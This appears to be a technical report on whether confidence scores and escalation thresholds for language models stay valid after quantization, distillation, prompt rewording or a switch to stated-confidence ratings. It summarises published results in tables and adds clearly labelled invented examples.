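In models that handle both images and text, quantization's effect on calibration depends on the training data and on which part of the model is quantized. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that rounding noise from quantization often improved calibration in models trained on carefully selected data. Calibration got worse in models trained on noisier web data. Quantizing the part that processes text raised calibration error by 98%, while quantizing only the part that processes images did much less harm.

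### Does the ranking survive?

Cacioli (2026) measured ranking quality directly in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in Q5_K_M, a popular format that uses between five and six bits per weight. The confidence score was the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

| Subject | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, Q5_K_M |
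|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 |

The four subjects kept the same order (a rank correlation of 1), which Cacioli describes as perfect stability. But four items have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into the same order at random, and history and geography were only 0.004 apart at 16 bits. The AUROC values, which are more informative than the correlation, changed by at most 0.04 and in both directions, so quantization did not destroy the ranking in this model.

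Cacioli also computed the M-ratio, which adjusts ranking quality for the model's task performance. On this measure, arts moved from last to first when the precision changed, and the rank correlation was 0. That result also depends on only four subjects, and the M-ratio becomes unstable when the underlying performance measure is low, as it was for several of them. Operators should repeat the test on the model they deploy before using either ranking to decide where to set stricter thresholds.

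### What happens to thresholds at lower precision?

Yang and colleagues came close to testing a stale threshold with SQuAD 2.0. Their model had to label each question as answerable or unanswerable from the accompanying passage. Choosing the more likely label is the same as applying a threshold of 0.5 to the probability of "answerable". This threshold stayed the same after quantization, although nobody had tuned it for the original model.

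With GPTQ and sample texts from Wikipedia, the quantized models agreed with the originals on only 74% of questions. The share of questions they labelled answerable shifted by an average of 23 percentage points across the eight models. An assistant that answers only questions it considers answerable would have either answered or declined far more often after quantization.

The choice of sample texts made a large difference. DPQ chooses questions on which the original model's top two options are close together, so that GPTQ preserves the model's behavior where its answers are easily changed. With the same quantizer and number of bits, using 75% such questions and 25% general text raised agreement to 85% and reduced the average shift to 10 points.

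One very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounts for much of the problem. Without it, DPQ's average shift was 0.9 points, which implies that this model moved by more than 70. With Wikipedia texts, the shifts were more widespread. Even if Llama-3.2-1B had moved by the full 100 points, the other seven models must have moved by about 12 points on average.

The same recipe worked less well on the six datasets where every question has an answer. DPQ's 75% mix agreed with the original model on 82% of those questions, compared with 86% for NF4. Yang and colleagues conclude that operators should choose the sample texts to suit the decisions their system makes.

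*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested conformal thresholds fitted under one combination of precision and temperature and applied under another, using eight models and four datasets. In the worst mismatch, coverage fell below its target for all eight models on every dataset. On DBpedia-14, where the task is to categorize encyclopedia entries, average coverage under mismatched settings ranged from 0.777 to 0.952 across models.

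These results average over several precisions at a deployment temperature of 0.5, so they do not isolate the effect of quantization. The paper concludes that the low temperature was enough to make the thresholds sensitive, whatever the precision. An operator who changes only the precision might see a smaller loss.

#### Refitting at the new precision

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested how well a system can perform when its operator refits the threshold after quantization. Three models answered 1,172 science questions from ARC-Challenge at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At each precision, the study used half of the questions to find the loosest threshold that kept a statistical upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%. It then tested the threshold on the other half and repeated the process with 500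 random splits.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy on all questions | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Splits with over 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 87.4% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| | 8 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 7.0% | 8% |
| | 4 | 84.6% | 75.6% | 6.9% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.4% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
| | 8 | 81.8% | 70.2% | 6.8% | 11% |
| | 4 | 79.3% | 61.8% | 6.5% | 8% |
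| Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 77.7% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9% |
| | 8 | 76.0% | 20.7% | 4.5% | 11% |
| | 4 | 74.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 15% |

The average error rate stayed below the 10% limit in every row. But 8% to 15% of splits exceeded the limit, and the method is meant to keep that share to 5% or less. This was already a problem at 16 bits, so quantization did not cause it, although Gemma's 4-bit version exceeded the limit most often. That version answered only about 34 of the 586 test questions in a typical split, so as few as four errors could put it over the limit.

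After refitting, Qwen and Llama answered 8 to 9 percentage points fewer questions at 4 bits than at 16. Gemma lost four fifths of its answers, keeping only 6%, although its accuracy dropped by less than 4 points. The study attributes this loss to greater uncertainty in the 4-bit version's scores. Gemma also had little room for more errors, since at 16 bits the method already had to reject 70% of its answers to meet the target. In a cascade, the 4-bit Gemma would save almost nothing, because nearly every request would go on to the larger model.

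The study never applied a threshold fitted at 16 bits to a 4-bit version of the model. Its results therefore show that refitting can keep the average error rate under the target, but not how high the error rate would have been without refitting.

### Distilled models

In standard distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the whole probability distribution of a large one (the teacher). A perfect match would give the same scores, and the old threshold would carry over. But the student has fewer weights and can only approximate the teacher. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that this training passes on accuracy but not necessarily calibration. Close imitation can also be harmful, because if the teacher is overconfident in a wrong answer, the student learns to give that answer a high probability too (*Trust the uncertain teacher*, 2026).

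A literature search found only a few studies that compare a teacher's calibration with its student's. The clearest figures come from *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), which used AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5%, but its accuracy was only 44.7%. After standard distillation, the student's average confidence was 48% and its accuracy was 26.6%.

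The student was overconfident by 21 percentage points, compared with 30 for the teacher, but its scores were much lower. If an operator had kept a threshold of 0.7 when replacing the teacher, the system would probably have escalated far more often. Lowering the threshold would bring the escalation rate back down but let many wrong answers through. The student's accuracy of 26.6% was not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so these results may be a poor guide to students that are good at their task.

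The same paper reduced the student's overconfidence by training it on the probabilities of a small classifier instead of the teacher's output probabilities. The classifier, which was trained on the teacher's internal activations to predict the answers, had an average confidence of 52% and an accuracy of 50.3%. The student trained on its probabilities had a confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%, a gap of about 6 points. The original student therefore seems to have learned much of its overconfidence from the teacher's output probabilities.

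Calibration also depends on whether the student learns from the teacher's full distribution or only from its top choice, because training pushes the student's probabilities toward the targets, as in pretraining. If the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.7 on a certain kind of question, a student trained on the full distribution also learns 0.7. For a student trained on the top choice, the target is always A, so its probability for A approaches 1. A threshold of 0.9 would reject the first student's answer and accept the second's, although both students answer A.

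*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that students trained on the teacher's top choice were calibrated as predictors of that choice, but students trained on the teacher's full distribution were not. When a student trained on top choices gives a token a probability of 0.9, the teacher would pick that token about 90% of the time. How often that token is correct also depends on the teacher's accuracy.

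Customers usually cannot find out which method a vendor used, or whether a small model is distilled, which is one reason the cause of the lost signal in GPT-4.1-mini remains unknown. Results from quantization are not a safe substitute for direct tests of distilled models, because a quantized model keeps an approximation of every original weight, while a student model has different weights. Felicio also lists distillation among the changes for which the link between total variation and flips is untested.

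## How far does a change of prompt move token probabilities?

Editing the prompt can change a model's confidence scores even when the model and its precision stay the same. Light rewording may move a typical score by only 0.05, but adding an instruction about the form of the answer can triple the average score. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first can move nearly every score toward 1.

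### Why the same question gets a different score

Two prompts with the same meaning are still different inputs to the model, so they produce different logits.

The probability of an answer is also split among the different ways of wording it. A reply that means yes might begin with "Yes", "yes" or "The customer wants", and the prompt affects how much probability each opening gets. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) scored short answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. When a model's answer was right, its own wording scored 0.83 on average, while the dataset's wording of the right answer scored 0.46 after the same prompt, even though the two wordings were sometimes identical.

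A new output format can also move the decision to a different token, as the following invented example shows.

### From "Yes" to "true"

Suppose a system asks a language model whether an email requests a refund, and accepts the answer if its token probability is at least 0.8. Given the plain question, the model assigns a first-token probability of 0.62 to "Yes", 0.17 to "No", 0.13 to "The" and 0.05 to "yes". Other tokens share the remaining 0.03. The score is 0.62, which is below 0.8, so the system escalates the email.

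The developer then adds the line "Answer only Yes or No". This moves most of the probability of "The" and "yes" to the two permitted words, so "Yes" now has 0.78 and "No" has 0.21. The odds of "Yes" over "No" are still about 3.7 to 1, but the score has risen by 0.16.

Dividing by the total probability of the permitted words removes this effect, because 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.17) and 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.21) are both about 0.79. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found that this step changed ECE by an average of 0.149 across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. In the most extreme case, it cut ECE from 0.891 to 0.066. A software update that adds or removes the step can therefore make a threshold stale even if the prompt stays the same.

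Next, the developer asks for a JSON object, a structured format that other programs can read. It has one field for the reason, followed by a field that is either true or false. In 80% of its attempts, the model writes a reason that supports "true", and in 20% it writes one that supports "false". After either reason, the matching value has a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "true" is an average over every reason r the model could write:

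P(true) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(true | r) = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794

Each reply contains only one reason, so the system records a score of about 0.99 whichever value the model gives. The threshold of 0.8 used to stop this email, but now nearly every attempt passes it, including the one in five where the model answers "false".

The score also depends on which tokens the code reads. A JSON object starts with an opening brace, so the first token's probability is close to 1 whatever the decision. Averaging over the whole object also hides uncertainty about the decision. If nine tokens of punctuation and field names have a probability of 1 and the deciding token has 0.62, the geometric mean of all ten is 0.95.

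### Example order and formatting in earlier models

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to label another as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

The model tended to repeat labels that were common among the prompt's examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. When the prompt gave three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model called almost 90% of the reviews negative. It also favored labels that are common words. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

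Zhao and colleagues found that these biases typically shift the whole score distribution. With one prompt, the model gave "positive" such high probabilities that the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%, because the scores already ranked the examples well.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing, separators and option numbering. On one task, this moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points. A format that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. They measured accuracy rather than confidence, so their results can't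 show how many scores crossed a threshold while the answer stayed the same.

### Dividing out a prompt's bias

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labelled data, which they named contextual calibration. "Calibration" here means zeroing an instrument, as one does with a weighing scale. The operator runs the prompt with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Ideally, the model would give "positive" and "negative" 50% each, but with one prompt it gave "positive" 61.8%. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input cancels this bias:

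corrected pᵢ = (pᵢ / eᵢ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ / eⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of label i for the real input, and eᵢ is its probability for the content-free one. The denominator only makes the results sum to one.

With this prompt, the score for a review labelled positive drops from 0.70 to 0.59, while the score for one labelled negative rises from 0.70 to 0.79. A confidence threshold of 0.75 would then accept the negative label and reject the positive one. No threshold on the original scores could have separated them, because they were equal.

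The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but it removes only a bias toward particular labels. If a new prompt doubles every logit, a content-free input that scored 50% for each label still scores 50%, so the correction does nothing about the more extreme scores that other inputs now get.

Dividing by the probabilities from a content-free input can also add bias instead of removing it. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the model gives yes a higher probability than no, perhaps because the two texts match.

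### Changed instructions in recent models

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found that light rewording had a small effect. They used ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the scores of answers with the same meaning. Across 11 models, the standard deviation of the token-based score averaged 0.06 on one set of questions and 0.05 on another. Shifts of that size could move answers across a threshold of 0.8, mostly those that score between about 0.7 and 0.9. Every version told the model to give only the answer, so the form of the reply stayed much the same.

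The effect was larger in Weng, Li and Martin (2026), *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, which tested seven models that judge whether images, alone or with a written request, are safe. Each of 15 prompts asked for U (unsafe) or S (safe) as the first token. The score was the probability of U divided by the combined probability of U and S. For the same input, the score's standard deviation across the prompts averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. Some prompts also allowed an explanation after the label, but 87% of the variance arose among prompts with the same output rules.

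The table shows the AUROC for the worst, median and best of the 15 prompts on UnsafeBench, one of the two benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that an unsafe image scores higher than a safe one.

| Model | Lowest AUROC | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.486 | 0.754 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.430 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.493 | 0.766 | 0.789 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.467 | 0.781 | 0.794 |
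| Gemma-3-12B | 0.351 | 0.792 | 0.805 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.494 | 0.698 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.515 | 0.652 | 0.712 |

For five of the models, the median prompt ranked images almost as well as the best one. But every model had at least one prompt that ranked them about as poorly as guessing, or worse, and a new threshold can't fix a poor ranking. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma, even the prompt with the lowest average penalty (−log p for the true label) on the training data had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. That prompt made more errors than a typical prompt, but its penalty was lowest because the errors were less confident.

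Averaging the scores from all 15 prompts gave a lower ECE than the best single prompt in 10 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, but averaging takes 15 model calls per input. Weng and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which estimates a prompt's bias from a batch of real inputs. It lowered the ECE of the prompt they tested in only 5 of the 14 combinations.

#### The same answer after different prompts

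Kim and Kang isolated the effect of the prompt by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset pairs. The table shows the average score of the same answers after five different prompts, and how well that score separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Text before the answer | Average score | AUROC |
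|---|---|---|
| Question, with "Answer:" at the end of the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Longer instruction with a reply template, then "Guess:" | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| The same, plus a request for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Moving "Answer:" to the other side of the chat template made little difference. Asking for a short guess had the largest effect, tripling the average score and greatly improving the ranking. Short answers probably scored so low after a plain question because the model could also reply with a full sentence. Asking for a probability raised the average by another 0.07 but barely changed AUROC, so a new threshold could probably compensate.

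Between the first and last rows, ECE rose or fell by an average of 0.29. The scores were usually below the models' accuracy after the plain question, and always above it after the full prompt. The full prompt therefore improved calibration in eight of the ten combinations with an accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below 50%. The average ECE over all 20 combinations hardly changed (0.309 and 0.308) because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

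The models wrote these answers in reply to the last prompt in the table, and an answer tends to score higher after the prompt that produced it. In a live system each prompt would produce its own answers, so the rise from 0.15 to 0.73 probably overstates what an operator would see. Answers that were both written and scored under the short-guess instruction had an AUROC of 0.775, close to the 0.757 in the last row. Switching between two prompts that both demand short answers may therefore do little harm to the ranking.

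Lettered options also reduced the effect. For four of the five models, ECE then differed by at most 0.057 between a prompt that asked only for a letter and one that also asked for a probability. The order of the options can still matter, as Khan and T found when they used reordering to detect errors.

### Are newer models steadier?

Newer and larger models are not reliably steadier when the prompt changes. The exception among the five models in the multiple-choice test was the newest, Qwen3.5-9B, whose ECE changed by 0.343 on one dataset and 0.148 on the other. Kim and Kang repeated their main test on four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and ECE changed by 0.31 to 0.36. In Weng and colleagues' results, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had about the same AUROC range as the 4-billion-parameter one.

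Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy across four prompt variants in ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and this gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks and was not statistically significant on any of them. On film reviews, accuracy varied by 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and by 50 for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice as large.

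In Xia and colleagues' test of light rewordings, larger models were slightly steadier, but the trend differed between model families and scoring methods. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared five prompt styles for questions about cause and effect, and none consistently gave the best calibration across models and datasets.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, with GPT-4o the main exception, so it may not apply to the strongest commercial models of late 2026. None of these experiments isolated the effect of a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message.

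### Written reasoning before the answer

Asking a model to reason first moves the answer away from the start of the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested how this affects software that reads only the first character. On ARC-Challenge science questions, average measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, because many replies began with words such as "The" or "Let". When they then made the models end the same replies with a single letter, accuracy returned to 81%. A confidence score taken from the first token would fail in the same way, because it would measure how likely the reply is to open with a certain word.

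Even when the code reads the right token, reasoning written before it often makes that token nearly certain, as in the JSON example. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token answer almost fully determined the rest of GPT-3's output, so they corrected only the first token's probabilities.

Token probabilities can still rank answers after written reasoning, as GPT-4.1-mini's did on several of Indeed's checks. Kim and Kang did not test reasoning before the answer. Separating the effect of reasoning from that of post-training would require scoring the same model on the same questions with and without reasoning.

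### Keeping a tuned threshold after a prompt change

Most of these studies report how scores moved, not what happened to a system with a fixed threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* is an exception. It tuned a threshold on one prompt, with the same 10% error limit as in its quantization tests, and applied it unchanged to two others, one in formal academic wording and one that asked for explicit reasoning steps. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge.

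| Prompt | Threshold | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Tuned on this prompt | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Formal | Kept from default | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Reasoning | Kept from default | 67.4% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning | Refitted | 36.0% | 6.7% |

The formal wording did almost no harm. With the reasoning prompt, the system would answer 674 of 1,000 questions instead of 869, but give 137 wrong answers instead of 63. A change in the scale of the confidence scores alone can't explain this, because if the answers and their order by confidence had stayed the same, the 674 accepted answers would all have been among the original 869, with at most 63 errors. Refitting brought the error rate back under the limit, but the system then answered only 36% of questions.

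The position of the answer may be part of the cause. The score comes from a single pass through the model, so the system may have read the option probabilities where the reasoning was supposed to begin. With Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the old threshold instead rejected too many answers, so an operator can't assume that a reasoning prompt always makes an old threshold too lenient.

Weng and colleagues used an untuned cut-off of 0.5 for all 15 prompts. Among the tenth of inputs with the most variable scores, between 34% and 41% of the prompts produced the minority verdict, out of a possible maximum of 47% with 15 prompts. Among the tenth with the least variable scores, at most 17% did. They also cite Safety-Flag, a benchmark on which paraphrasing a moderation policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points.

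Kim and Kang tested a related kind of reuse by fitting a rescaling to the scores after one prompt and applying it to the scores of the same answers after another. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Reusing an isotonic rescaling between the plain question and the full prompt raised the Brier score from below 0.20 to about 0.32 in both directions, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a score of 0.5.

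A tuned threshold can also keep working under a new prompt. *AdaDec* (2025) describes a code-generation system that uses an entropy threshold to decide when to look ahead before choosing a token. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the best threshold was about 0.985 on the original data, 0.974 on a set of data-science problems and 0.918 on another set with a very different prompt style. *AdaDec* concludes that operators generally need to relearn the threshold only after a fundamental change to the model's confidence, such as fine-tuning. That advice is based on one small model and one kind of task, and the reasoning prompt's effect on Qwen3-4B shows that it does not always hold elsewhere.

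## Is a confidence that the model states in words or numbers more stable?

A model's stated confidence usually changes less than its token probabilities when developers reword the instructions for a task. But most stated ratings are one of a few round numbers, so changing the model or the way it is asked for its confidence can move a large share of them across a threshold at once. Stated confidence is also often worse than token probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones, though neither is clearly better in models that reason before they answer.

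### Why systems ask for a rating

Many operators use stated confidence because their vendor returns no log probabilities. It also takes little extra computation, since it adds only an instruction to the prompt and a few tokens to the output, whereas measuring agreement requires sampling many answers.

A rating can also cover the meaning of a whole answer, which token probabilities may miss. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". The claim is false, but every token can have a high probability because each word fits the words before it.

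The model produces its rating token by token like any other text, so the rating depends on its training and on the wording of the request. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that among the most likely rating tokens, multiples of five held 92% of the probability in Llama 4 Maverick and 94% in Qwen3-235B. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate people, who also tend to express confidence in multiples of five.

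Stated confidence ratings change in jumps. Suppose a model gives "90" a probability of 0.48 and "95" a probability of 0.44. At temperature 0, it always writes 90. A slight update may leave that rating unchanged, but a slightly larger one makes the model write 95 on this question and probably on many similar ones.

Researchers disagree about what the rating measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers whether the model simply reads off the token probabilities behind its answer or evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that a rating mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer. Eight models answered questions, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice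 better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average, whereas log probabilities predicted both about equally well. If this conclusion is right, training that makes a model bolder or more cautious could shift its ratings while its accuracy stays the same.

### How round numbers break a threshold

Suppose a cascade receives 1,000 requests and accepts every answer with a stated confidence at or above its threshold. The table shows invented ratings before and after a model update.

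| Stated confidence | Requests, old model | Requests, updated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or lower | 100 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 250 | 600 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 50 |

With the old model and a threshold of 0.90, the cascade escalates 30% of requests. Raising the threshold to 0.91 adds the 400 requests rated 0.90, so the escalation rate jumps to 70%. Writing "above 0.90" in the code instead of "at least 0.90" has the same effect. No threshold gives a rate between 30% and 70%. To escalate half of the requests, an operator has to choose among the tied ones at random or use a second signal.

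The update raises 350 ratings from 0.90 to 0.95. At a threshold of 0.91, the escalation rate falls from 70% to 35%, although the average rating rises by less than 0.02. At a threshold of 0.90, the escalation rate stays at 30%. If the update had lowered those 350 ratings to 0.85 instead, the escalation rate at 0.90 would have risen to 65%.

### What the first studies found

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for stated confidence. It tests GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science and TruthfulQA questions. The table shows GPT-4's ECE for three confidence scores.

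| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated probability, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated on all three datasets, and asking for four guesses helped on the two harder ones. The advantage was less consistent in other models. On SciQ, both Claude models had a higher ECE with a single stated probability than with agreement. Tian and colleagues call the agreement score the model's conditional probability, but they estimated it from samples because many vendors didn't provide token probabilities. Their results therefore don't show that stated confidence is better calibrated than log probabilities.

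They also had the models choose a phrase such as "Likely" instead of a number. A system then needs a table that converts each phrase into a probability. GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.148 with values from a survey of 123 people and 0.028 with values fitted to its accuracy on labelled questions. A fitted table is specific to one model and can become outdated, just as a threshold can.

Xiong and colleagues got less favorable results when they tested five models on eight datasets. Most ratings were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, average ECE fell from 0.520 to 0.180, but AUROC rose only from 0.513 to 0.627. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering GSM8K's math problems, it got 93.6% right and rated every answer 100%. Its ECE was 0.064, but no threshold could have rejected any wrong answer without rejecting every answer. In a comparison on GPT-3, stated confidence had an average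 AUROC of 0.522, and the better token-based scores reached about 0.605.

Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, traced much of this disagreement to the prompts. They tested 17 prompts on 11 models and ten datasets, and Tian and colleagues' basic prompt gave better-calibrated ratings than Xiong and colleagues', especially in large models. The best prompt for large models asked for the probability that the answer is correct, listed sources of uncertainty to consider and gave five examples, which brought ECE down to about 0.07. This kind of elaborate prompt made small models' ratings worse, and the smallest model often copied a rating from the examples. An operator who switches to a smaller model may therefore need a new prompt as well as a new threshold.

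### How steady is the scale?

#### Between models and versions

Dai and Wang asked six models for a rating from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, math problems and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Most common rating | Share of answers with it | Share with the top three ratings | Accuracy at the most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 79% |
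| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 79% |

Moving to a smaller model of the same generation can change which confidence rating is most common. A threshold of 96 would reject the 51% of Qwen3-235B's answers rated 95. After a switch to Qwen3-30B, the same threshold would accept the 56% of answers rated 100, and 29% of those are wrong.

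Newer models still favor round numbers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on medical exam questions and reports that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol often gave probabilities exactly on the boundary between two of the groups used to measure calibration.

An upgrade can also make the ratings cluster too tightly to be useful. Kumaran found that Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, although none of the four models in that part of the study got half of the questions right. Gemma 3 27B's ratings on the same test varied enough to analyze. Gemma 4's ratings became usable when Kumaran had it choose from ten labelled confidence levels instead of giving a number.

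Not every new version brings such a change. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model families and found only small differences between versions of Mistral. Base models generally gave more varied ratings than post-trained ones, which suggests that post-training contributes to the bunching, though the study makes no causal claim. None of these studies measured how many decisions change when a model is updated and the threshold on stated confidence stays the same.

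#### When the scale on offer changes

Dai and Wang also varied the range of the ratings. When they raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models kept writing numbers near 100 instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. If a system converts ratings to a score between 0 and 1, a rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 100 but 0.875 on one from 60 to 100, so the same rating can fall below a threshold of 0.9.

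Unusual ranges reduced the preference for round numbers but did not remove it. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five, down from 94%. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. It lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 and, by their measure, made ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model. However, their ranking results may be unreliable. They report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their accuracy figures imply a maximum of about 0.62, because so many wrong answers share the top rating with right ones.

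A prompt can also ask directly for more varied ratings. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested such a prompt on models that check whether a text is faithful to its source. For GPT-4o, a measure of score spread rose from 66% to 89% and calibration error halved, but accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. Older models generally lost accuracy with this prompt, while the newest flagship models did not.

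Confidence stated in free wording is harder to use than confidence on a fixed scale. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), most leading models, including GPT-5, conveyed their confidence poorly through hedges such as "probably" unless the prompt was carefully designed.

#### When the wording changes

Stated confidence is most stable when the developer rewords the task but keeps the request for a rating the same. In Xia and colleagues' tests, its standard deviation across such rewordings was about 0.014, roughly a quarter of the token-based score's. The standard deviation rose to about 0.087 when they varied the scale and the key term in the request. Token probabilities are more stable under changes to the request if it comes in a separate message after the answer, because later text can't affect them.

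Other results on rewording the request differ widely. *Look It Up* (2025) tested two similar wordings of the request with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions, and the two sets of ratings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested much smaller models and found a correlation of only 0.126 between two formats. A new wording can break a threshold even when the correlation is high. If it lowers every rating by 0.05, the correlation is 1, but an answer previously rated 0.90 is now rated 0.85 and fails a threshold of 0.90.

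*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own reply than when the same answer was part of the user's message. Moving the rating step into a separate call that presents the answer as someone else's can therefore lower the scores.

#### When the same request runs twice

A rating can vary even when the model and prompt stay the same, because the model may sample a different number each time. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) repeated the request for each question and measured the standard deviation of the ratings. For Claude, the standard deviation averaged 0.021 on MMLU-Pro but 0.127 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At the GPQA level, an answer near a threshold of 0.9 could pass on one call and fail on the next. A token probability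 for a fixed prompt and answer doesn't have this sampling noise.

Ratings can also go missing. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a study of 33 models, the software could not read 980 of one model's 1,500 ratings and replaced each with 50. In a live cascade, that default would send all those answers to the stronger model. *Not One Belief* (2026) lost 96% of Qwen3's ratings in outputs that were cut short, because the model had put the rating inside its hidden reasoning.

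#### Steady ratings that carry no information

A confidence rating that never changes is stable but useless. Xia and colleagues found that most confidence scores they tested changed little under rewording but barely distinguished between answers with different meanings. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), repeated false assertions could make models abandon correct answers, yet no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. In one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average went from 0.982 to 0.978. A threshold on such ratings would keep the same escalation rate even as the answers got worse.

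### How steady is the ranking?

In models that answer without reasoning first, token probabilities usually rank answers better than stated confidence does. Kumaran compared the two in four such models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical ratings and 0.53 to 0.65 for labelled levels. Ratings added little information about correctness beyond what the token probabilities provided.

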